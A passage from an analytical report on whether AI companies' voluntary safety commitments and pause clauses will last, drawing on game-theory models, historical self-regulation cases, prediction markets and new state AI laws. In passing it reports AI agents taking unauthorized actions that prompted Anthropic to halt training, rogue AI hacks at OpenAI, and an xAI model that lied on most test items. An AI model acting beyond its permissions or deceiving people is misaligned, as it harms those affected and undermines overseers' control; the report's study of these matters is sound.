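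Anthropic's recommendation for the industry at the same threshold is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by the most powerful governments, or its own staff, including its chief executive, couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to meet this standard only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too. The statement on 10 November therefore led to more work and scrutiny, but no pause. It's too early to judge whether Anthropic has complied, because outsiders would first need to see the reviewed report.

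Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about the danger. The organizers also cited its February decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included computer scientist Judea Pearl and psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November, the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

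The statement is mostly evidence of what people think of Anthropic's conduct, so it shouldn't change the count of broken promises. But it shows that withdrawing a pledge can hurt a company's reputation nine months later, at an awkward time when the company is selling shares. Companies that quietly dropped their emissions targets rarely faced anything similar.

Anthropic also announced in November that it would delay pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, by at least six weeks. Its share price rose afterward. Share prices move for many reasons, so one rise can't show that investors like safety delays, but it counts somewhat against the view that they will always punish them. If the six weeks began in November, they aren't over yet, and Anthropic could still shorten the delay.

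Anthropic's delay is longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in training, even though Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI still had a pause clause, but followed it only if the clause is read generously. In these two cases, the wording of the clause was a poor guide to how long the company would wait. To predict whether a company will delay a model, a forecaster may learn more from the company's finances, recent accidents and test results than from the text of its framework.

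### Few companies, copying one another

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all loosened their pause clauses, or added exceptions for rivals, between October 2024 and April 2025. If all three count as failures, the survival rate is zero, with the same wide confidence interval as for the three failed schemes in finance. Even that interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the three cases were independent.

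The companies clearly don't act independently. They read each other's frameworks and borrow from them. OpenAI praised others in its 2023 framework for publishing responsible scaling policies, and in the 2025 version it acknowledged taking ideas from Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had hoped its own policy would start a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy its safeguards, but they can copy an exception just as easily.

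Statisticians can estimate how much such copying reduces the evidence. If each pair of cases has a correlation of *r*, then *n* cases are worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With three companies and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5 cases. The AI companies' own record is the most relevant evidence a forecaster has, but it may amount to fewer than two independent observations of whether a commitment's wording survives.

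Companies could also copy each other's restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Anthropic's delay came about three months after OpenAI's pause, but outsiders can't tell whether the pause influenced it.

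A forecast covering several companies depends on how closely their decisions are linked. Suppose each of three companies has a 50% chance of keeping a pause clause for the next two years. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all three would drop it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If they always made the same choice, it would be 50%. A regulator who relies on at least one company remaining careful should worry more about the 50% figure.

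The table shows the results of the wording, compliance and restraint tests for each event. "Not tested" means the company didn't face a situation in which it could have passed or failed the test.

| Event | Wording | Compliance | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds an exception for rivals and admits to a late round of tests, October 2024 | Fails | Small failure | Not tested |
| Google DeepMind makes a hold optional, February 2025 | Fails | Not tested | Not tested |
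| OpenAI adds an exception for rivals, April 2025 | Fails | Not tested | Not tested |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, then activates level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | Fails | Passes | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Fails | Passes, since the policy allowed amendments | Not tested |
| OpenAI pauses some training and delays Astra, August 2026 | No change | Disputed | Passes, though briefly |
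| OpenAI releases Astra with a Critical rating, September 2026 | No change | Passes in OpenAI's own judgment | Mixed |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No change | Passes | Passes |
| Anthropic says it has met its AI research threshold, November 2026 | No change | Too early to say | Not tested, since no pause was required |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks, November 2026 | No change | Not tested | Passes if the delay lasts |

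## The case for arguing from incentives instead of precedent

Every comparison so far differs from AI in an important way. For example, nuclear utilities didn't compete for customers in the 1980s, and the biologists who paused in 1974 gave up no revenue. Some people conclude that analogies mislead more than they help, and that a forecaster should instead ask what a company gains or loses by keeping its promise.

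This view is common inside the AI industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development deliberately. According to the statement, each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

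### Why firms undersupply self-regulation

Maitland (1985), in *The Limits of Business Self-Regulation*, attributed the failures of self-regulation to its benefits usually being public goods. A firm can enjoy them without contributing, which is the free-rider problem that Lenox also described. Maitland found it ironic that people turn to self-regulation where markets have failed, since market competition makes it hard for firms to regulate themselves.

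He thought the problem was worse in the United States, where business is very fragmented and the law makes it hard for firms to act together. In some other countries, a central business organization manages collective action. Forty-one years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar barrier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

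### A race between two firms

Suppose two AI companies have each promised to delay any model whose safeguards aren't ready, and both now have such a model. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars, using invented figures. The other company faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its promise | 6 | 1 |
| Company breaks its promise | 8 | 4 |

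A company's best reply is the choice that leaves it best off, given what its rival does. Breaking its promise gets a company 8 instead of 6 if the rival keeps its promise, and 4 instead of 1 if the rival breaks it. Breaking is therefore the best reply in both cases, so both companies break their promises and get 4 each, when they would have got 6 each by keeping them.

Now suppose that breaking the promise costs a company $2.5 billion in fines and lost customers. If its rival keeps the promise, breaking it pays $5.5 billion, which is less than keeping it would pay. If its rival breaks the promise, breaking it pays $1.5 billion and keeping it pays $1 billion. Each company therefore does best by doing what the other does. A company would keep its promise regardless of its rival only if breaking it cost more than $3 billion, and neither company would keep it if breaking it cost less than $2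 billion.

Anthropic's current policy of matching its competitors on the strictest safeguards makes sense if the real cost is in that middle range. There, a forecaster learns more from what a company expects its rivals to do than from how sincere the company is.

A company also has a reason to keep its promise if breaking it could cause an accident, but only to the extent that the company would pay for the damage. A 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage has an expected cost of $5 billion. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and other people bear the rest. Legal penalties are smaller still. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* puts the maximum fine under California's Senate Bill 53 at $1 million per violation. At that rate, fines would reach the $2 billion threshold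 in this example only after 2,000 violations.

Companies face this choice again with each new model, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose there is no penalty, but each company would stop cooperating for good if the other broke its promise once. Breaking the promise gains a company $2 billion now and loses it $2 billion in every later round, so keeping the promise pays if the company expects at least one more round on average. That requires at least a 50% chance of another round after each one. The chance would be lower if companies thought the next model might settle the race, and *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

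### When the winner takes everything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a decisive race of that kind. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

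How much safety a team gives up also depends on *e*, its enmity toward the other teams. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a small cut in safety makes a team more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely if it wins. With *n* teams, these effects balance when safety equals *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 1 ÷ 2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero.

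Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if teams know more about each other. With *μ* = 2, which makes ability more important than skipping precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
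| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivalry makes disaster more likely, and in most cases so does adding teams. More surprisingly, information can also raise the risk, since a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. This is awkward for safety frameworks, because companies that follow them test their models' abilities and often publish the results. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

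The model contains no promises and no penalties for breaking them. A forecaster can reasonably use it to predict what happens if safety frameworks have no force, but not to determine whether they have any.

### Pledges that a rival can punish

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) does include promises in its model, in which two developers race toward a large prize. Following safety precautions costs money and takes time. A developer that skips them works 1.5 times as fast in the main version, but it may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

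If the chance of that disaster is above about 78%, developers take precautions out of self-interest. Below about 33%, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk. In between, both would be better off if both were careful, but competition pushes them to be careless. The model counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so if a disaster also hurt the public, precautions would be worthwhile at lower risks too.

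Han and colleagues then let the developers sign a pledge to take precautions, which takes effect only if both sign. If one breaks the pledge, the other can slow it down, but doing so also slows the punisher. They simulated a population in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. In much of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to sign, take precautions only if the other developer also signed, and punish cheating. Pledges also worked when an outside institution punished cheating. When punishing hurt the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated anyway.

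Safety frameworks mostly lack these conditions. Each company writes its own promise, which applies whether or not its rivals have made one, and rivals can do little to punish a company that breaks its promise. Han and colleagues suggest damaging its public reputation instead. The statement against Anthropic in November was a punishment of this kind, though it doesn't seem to have changed the policy.

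Laws could punish broken promises more reliably, but a company can respond by promising less. Gallagher reports that shortly before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. The framework was much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and contained no binding safeguards. Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy.

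### Will investors or customers decide?

Gallagher describes an early prediction based on incentives. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Training the best models takes billions of dollars, and in their view the investors and computing companies that provide the money won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Even a company that cares about safety would have to act like any other profit-maximizer to remain competitive.

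Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors didn't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one of the company's executives told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher describes a more blatant case, in which xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, xAI released one that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding.

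But "discarded" is too strong for what Anthropic did. Williams and Freund note that it still promises to keep certain protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It gave up the most burdensome promise and kept others, as we would expect from the two-firm example.

Hermle and Leicht's argument also doesn't easily explain the summer of 2026, when investors evidently tolerated some expensive delays. OpenAI's pause was costly, and on 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company shut down its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its AI agents took unauthorized actions. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

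Amodei has long argued that competition can favor safety, and he describes Anthropic's goal as a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safer. For this to work, somebody has to reward the safer company. Customers might pay more for a model that won't attack strangers' computers, and talented researchers might prefer a careful employer. In the two-firm example, a $2.5 billion reward for keeping a promise has the same effect on a company's choice as a $2.5 billion penalty for breaking it.

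There is some evidence for this. Rivals soon adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that many talented employees care about safety. But *Pacing the Frontier* also says that no company can easily slow down alone, so employees' preferences evidently don't offset the pressure. Amodei now agrees, at least in part. In September 2026 he called for slower development and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but he wanted limits on the pace of progress to be coordinated across the industry.

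Anthropic announced its pretraining delay in November without waiting for an agreement. If it completes the delay, that will be better evidence for Amodei's original argument than any of the frameworks, because the delay is expensive.

### Convenient comparisons and convenient stories

People who argue from incentives often complain that forecasters choose whichever reference class suits their conclusion. Someone who trusts AI companies can cite the nuclear institute, while a skeptic can cite the bankers' climate alliance. Neither has to change their mind, because each can point to a real difference between AI and the other's example.

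However, people can choose causal stories to suit their conclusions as easily as they can choose precedents. One person can argue that a company will keep its promise because an accident would ruin it, and another that it will break the promise because falling behind would ruin it. Both effects are real, and the forecast depends on which is larger. Putting the argument in a mathematical model doesn't remove this problem. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, changing the enmity between two teams from 1 to 0.5 cut the chance of disaster from 50% to zero, and nobody knows how to measure enmity between AI companies.

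Arguments from incentives are better than base rates at predicting whether a change will make a promise more or less likely to hold. If a rival makes the same promise or a government raises the penalty for breaking it, the promise should become more likely to hold, even if nobody can calculate by how much. The advantage of a base rate is that it comes from past events, so other people can check the count.

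### What forecasters predicted

Some people made numerical forecasts that can now be checked, many of them on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Eleven days after Anthropic published its policy, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether companies would pause models before 2025 because of dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance of a pause in training, or 3% if a model passed a test of whether it could copy itself and survive without help. No company paused, and no model passed the test.

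A broader question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), was about a pause before 2026 in all training runs above some size. Forecasters gave this 5% at one point, 2.5% at another, and 0.1% by late 2025. Traders on a play-money copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, gave it 12% at one point and 4% at another. None of the three companies is known to have announced such a pause by the deadline.

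Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on Anthropic alone, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them to pause*. Only a pause of at least a month would count, and Habryka would judge the result with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who thought a pause reasonably likely. Habryka said the answer would be No if Anthropic replaced its commitments with ones that weren't clearly stronger. The market's probability of a pause was once 21%, but it fell to about zero after Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger wrote that his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

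In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI experts, and an average of five or six answered each question. Their median forecast was a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027. They put the chance of mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026 at only 15%. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

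The companies have come close to making the joint commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. An endorsement isn't a commitment, so a strict judge might still answer No unless the companies go further before the end of the year.

### What a single result can prove

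The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Event | Forecast | Deadline | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company pauses training over a dangerous capability | 1% | End of 2024 | No | 0.0001 |
| One of three companies pauses all large training runs | 4% | End of 2025 | No known pause | 0.0016 |
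| Anthropic's 2023 security commitments cause a month-long pause | 21% | None | Probably No | 0.044 |
| Any of four companies pauses any AI training or development for safety | 13% | End of 2026 | Probably Yes | 0.757 |
| Three of the largest companies jointly commit to constraints | 50% | End of 2026 | Disputed | 0.25 either way |

The 13% comes from a real-money market, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 seems to meet the market's terms.

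The No is weak evidence that the 4% forecast was more accurate than the 12% one, which would have scored worse, at 0.0144. If the true chance of a pause before 2026 was 12%, there would still have been no pause 88% of the time, and the 4% forecast would have scored better each time despite being less accurate. One forecaster gave No a 96% chance and the other gave it 88%, so a No favors the first by a ratio of only 1.09. It would take 27 independent questions like this, all ending in No, to favor the lower forecasts by ten to one. A Yes would have been much stronger evidence, favoring the 12% forecast by three to one.

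Some forecasters also expected the right event in the wrong year. Anyone who bet on a safety pause before 2025 or 2026 lost, but OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. Metaculus forecasters at one point gave a 10% chance to a joint statement by three leading companies before 2026, and the four companies' endorsements came about eight months after that deadline. If Anthropic completes its six-week delay, people who bet in Habryka's market that it would stop for a month will have been right about the length but could still lose, because its 2023 security commitments were not the cause.

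These results can't show whether arguing from incentives or from precedent produces better forecasts, because the published probabilities don't include the reasoning behind them. Forecasters who assumed that no company would stop alone did well through 2025 and badly in 2026. The Hugging Face break-in had probably weakened OpenAI's incentive to carry on as before. Participants in the 2023 workshop had expected accidents to affect governments in a similar way. They gave US limits on computing power for AI training a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't. A forecaster who argues from incentives therefore also has to estimate how likely an accident is, usually from how often accidents have happened before.

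## Which features separate commitments that lasted from those that did not

Forecasters who agree on every fact about nuclear operators and banks can still disagree about AI companies, because they disagree about which similarities matter. If the nuclear program lasted because an accident at one operator would hurt the others, AI companies seem fairly likely to keep their commitments, since they share that risk. If it lasted because the government could close a reactor, AI companies seem much less likely to keep them.

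### Seven features that might matter

Cost is the most obvious candidate, because a company gains more by breaking a promise that is more expensive to keep. The climate alliance expected banks to turn away some borrowers, and it collapsed in four and a half years. Video game publishers have kept their commitment to rate games since 1994, and the ratings seldom stop a sale. But Meta ended its American fact-checking program after eight years, even though the program was cheap.

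A promise should also last longer if outsiders can measure whether a firm is keeping it. Satellites could show soy growing on newly cleared land, and the derivatives dealers cleared their paperwork backlog against milestones everyone could check. The Better Chicken Commitment doesn't fit this pattern well, because companies had met only 6% of the commitments due even though its requirements are specific.

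Outside inspectors catch firms that would otherwise report whatever suits them. The nuclear institute sent inspectors and probably made plants safer, while the chemical industry's program let companies grade themselves and didn't reduce their pollution. But expecting inspection can also lead companies to promise less, as seems to have happened with the EU disinformation code.

Peers, customers and insurers can punish those who break a commitment, even where no law applies. Biologists in 1974 depended on recognition from each other, soy traders depended on buyers such as McDonald's, and reactor operators depended on their insurers. But Responsible Care has lasted 37 years, even though the chemical industry's association expelled no member for ignoring it in at least the first decade.

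A legal backstop punishes cheats and reassures honest firms that their rivals can't easily undercut them. Brokers have to belong to FINRA to stay in business, and the RSPB's review found better results among voluntary schemes with government support or a credible threat of regulation. The Soy Moratorium counts against this feature, because it lasted more than 19 years without a law behind it and a state law then helped to end it.

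The number of firms with shared exposure matters because firms in a small group have less reason to free-ride and can spot cheating more easily. But Bear Stearns built up its mortgage holdings even though only five investment banks joined the SEC's voluntary program and the failure of one endangered the others.

Finally, a company under pressure will usually amend a promise if that is easier than breaking it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all rewrote their own pause clauses, while FINRA needs the SEC's approval to change its rules. A commitment that is hard to rewrite can still fail. No bank could change the climate alliance's commitment alone, so the largest American banks left, and the remaining members voted to loosen it.

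### What the law now requires of AI companies

The legal backstop has changed most since 2023. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law also bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

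SB 53 makes passing the compliance test a legal duty but mostly leaves the wording test to the company, which can weaken its framework if it explains why. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them.

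The first serious incident, the OpenAI hack, also fell outside SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed, called that a mistake.

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a beginning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls the law a critical first step but says California must strengthen its ability to evaluate companies' claims.

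New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally differed substantially from California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Large developers must register with the state and publish a framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the public has no right to see the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

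Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the only state to require independent audits. Dunne (2026) thinks the three state laws look like an intentionally coordinated set. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that each large developer must hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. The audits don't start until January 2028. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

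The European Union has a code of practice that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and its original timetable let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the code with the American bills. The code and the bills all expect a developer to publish a framework and to assess and reduce its models' risks. The code covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation. But according to the trade association CCIA, companies may choose internal assessments instead of external ones.

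Wiener's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this "kill switch". A new California bill may come closer to requiring restraint. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a proposal from the state's attorney general and a state senator to slow AI development with "speed limits".

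Congress could strengthen these state laws or override them. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A forecaster therefore has to estimate how long the state laws backing a voluntary commitment will last, as well as the commitment itself.

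Courts may also discourage companies from dropping their commitments. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. A safety practice that most AI companies adopt voluntarily can therefore become the legal standard of care. This legal pressure would weaken if the companies all abandoned the practice together, as they have tended to do with their pause clauses.

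### Government testing, outside evaluators and investors

Outsiders also have more access to the companies' models than in 2023, mostly because the companies allow it. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let a federal center test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

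In August, leading AI companies agreed to a broader review at the White House. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration doesn't plan to publish the rules, so outsiders can't check whether a company has followed them or whether anyone has weakened them.

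These arrangements are voluntary, but the government has sometimes used stronger powers. According to CSIS, on 12 June it used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government can evidently restrict a model quickly, regardless of the developer's framework.

Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access employees have, so they could notice a careless test before Anthropic publishes its conclusions. But their access depends on another voluntary promise, so it can't make the framework much more secure than Anthropic wants.

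Anthropic's stock market listing adds a different kind of legal pressure, because American investors can sue a company over materially misleading statements in its filings. This gives the company a strong reason to describe its safety policy accurately. Anthropic's November statement about its AI research threshold was in such a filing. But a listed company can still weaken its framework if it tells investors, and its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

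### The cases side by side

The table below sorts twelve commitments by the seven features. It leaves out the egg, chicken and emissions pledges, which many companies made separately. A commitment counts as lasting if its main promise stood for at least ten years, or for as long as its makers had promised. Italics mark the four that didn't last. Many entries are rough judgments. LIBOR counts as lasting only because its rules stood for 27 years, even though banks broke them during that time.

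| Feature | Cases that had it | Cases that lacked it | AI in 2023 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to keep | 4 of 7 lasted: Responsible Care, nuclear institute, *SEC bank program*, brokers, hate speech code, *disinformation code*, *Meta fact-checking* | 4 of 5 lasted: *climate alliance*, LIBOR, DNA moratorium, flu pause, soy | No, for pause clauses | No; OpenAI reported "great cost" from a partial pause |
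| Easy to measure | 6 of 7 lasted: nuclear institute, *SEC bank program*, brokers, hate speech code, DNA moratorium, flu pause, soy | 2 of 5 lasted: Responsible Care, *climate alliance*, LIBOR, *disinformation code*, *Meta fact-checking* | Partly; many thresholds were vague | Partly |
| Outside inspection | 4 of 5 lasted: nuclear institute, *SEC bank program*, brokers, hate speech code, soy | 4 of 7 lasted: Responsible Care, *climate alliance*, LIBOR, *disinformation code*, *Meta fact-checking*, DNA moratorium, flu pause | Very little | Partly; voluntary testing now, Illinois audits from 2028 |
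| Strong penalties from peers or customers | 5 of 5 lasted: nuclear institute, brokers, DNA moratorium, flu pause, soy | 3 of 7 lasted: Responsible Care, *SEC bank program*, *climate alliance*, LIBOR, hate speech code, *disinformation code*, *Meta fact-checking* | No | Weak; mostly public criticism |
| Legal backstop | 5 of 6 lasted: nuclear institute, brokers, hate speech code, *disinformation code*, DNA moratorium, flu pause | 3 of 6 lasted: Responsible Care, *SEC bank program*, *climate alliance*, LIBOR, *Meta fact-checking*, soy | No | Partly; California's law is in force, New York's starts in January |
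| Few participants with shared exposure | 5 of 6 lasted: nuclear institute, *SEC bank program*, LIBOR, DNA moratorium, flu pause, soy | 3 of 6 lasted: Responsible Care, *climate alliance*, brokers, hate speech code, *disinformation code*, *Meta fact-checking* | Yes | Yes, among the leading developers |
| No participant can rewrite it alone | 8 of 10 lasted: Responsible Care, nuclear institute, *SEC bank program*, *climate alliance*, LIBOR, brokers, hate speech code, DNA moratorium, flu pause, soy | 0 of 2 lasted: *disinformation code*, *Meta fact-checking* | No | No, though California requires a justification |

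Penalties from peers or customers look like the best predictor, because all five commitments that had them lasted, but this could be luck. If penalties made no difference and eight of the twelve commitments were going to last anyway, the chance that all five would be among those eight is 56 in 792, or about 7%. The chance of being misled is higher for a forecaster who looks at seven features. If the features were unrelated and each had a 7% chance of looking this good by luck, at least one would do so about 40% of the time.

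In the table's row on cost, promises that were more burdensome to keep lasted more often than less burdensome ones. This is probably because burdensome promises that collapsed within weeks never became famous, so the table leaves them out. The same omission could distort the other rows, which is a reason to doubt the whole table. The pattern is also poor evidence that a company should make its pause clause more burdensome.

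### Two rules that fit the same cases

A smaller table, which adds one case from AI, shows why we can't tell from hand-picked cases which feature matters. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford describes how Google removed that promise in 2025.

| Case | Legal backstop | One company can rewrite it alone | Lasted |
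|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear institute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Broker self-regulation | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU hate speech code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta's American fact-checking | No | Yes | No |
| Google's promise on weapons | No | Yes | No |
| AI framework in California, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | ? |

One forecaster says that a commitment lasts if it has legal backing, and another says that it lasts unless a single company can rewrite it. Both rules fit all five past cases. But the AI framework has legal backing and a single company can rewrite it, so the first forecaster expects it to last and the second expects it to fail. More cases like the past five wouldn't show which rule is right, because in those cases a commitment has legal backing exactly when no single company can rewrite it.

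The disinformation code does distinguish between the rules. It had a legal backstop, but each company chose its own commitments, and the companies cut them, which favors the rule about rewriting. The SEC's bank program counts against that rule, because it failed even though no bank could rewrite it. Requiring both a backstop and a text that no company can change alone would fit these two cases, but not the Soy Moratorium, which lasted 19 years without a backstop. A forecaster could explain each exception by adding another feature, but the rule would eventually become little more than a list of the cases.

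Seven yes-or-no features have 128 possible combinations. The twelve commitments cover only eleven of them, because the two scientific pauses have the same pattern. Both AI columns fall among the other 117, whether every "partly" is counted as a yes or as a no. Using this table to forecast whether AI commitments will hold therefore requires an assumption about how the features combine, and the twelve cases can't be used to test it.

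Matching similar cases helps less than one might hope, because they can differ in ways the table doesn't score. Cost is the only one of the seven features on which Responsible Care and the climate alliance score differently, but the climate alliance also faced hostile politicians, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of cost.

### Earlier comparisons with AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk took a similar approach in its 2021 case studies, starting with 20 examples of scientists or companies governing a risky technology and narrowing them to six that resembled AI and had enough information available. The two most successful cases were the 1975 Asilomar conference and the effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany.

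The study identified five factors that seemed to make self-governance more likely: an obvious risk, a government that might step in, a small field, support from gatekeepers such as journals, and support from respected scientists. But the most successful efforts had nearly all five, so we can't tell from them which ones mattered. A linear formula fitted to scores for all five factors would have six coefficients, counting the constant, and with only six cases it could normally fit any results exactly. The factors that make self-governance start, which the study examined, may also differ from those that make it last.

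Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. He chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how they were governed. He looked at whether each one posed security or safety risks, had both civilian and military uses, had high barriers to entry, and depended on physical assets that governments could control.

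Vermeer thinks an international system like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if it turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. If it is dangerous but widely accessible, he thinks the governance of genetic engineering may be a better model. This is a sensible way to choose a policy, but a forecaster can't use it to work out which of the four characteristics makes governance work, because every pair of technologies he compares differs in at least two of them.

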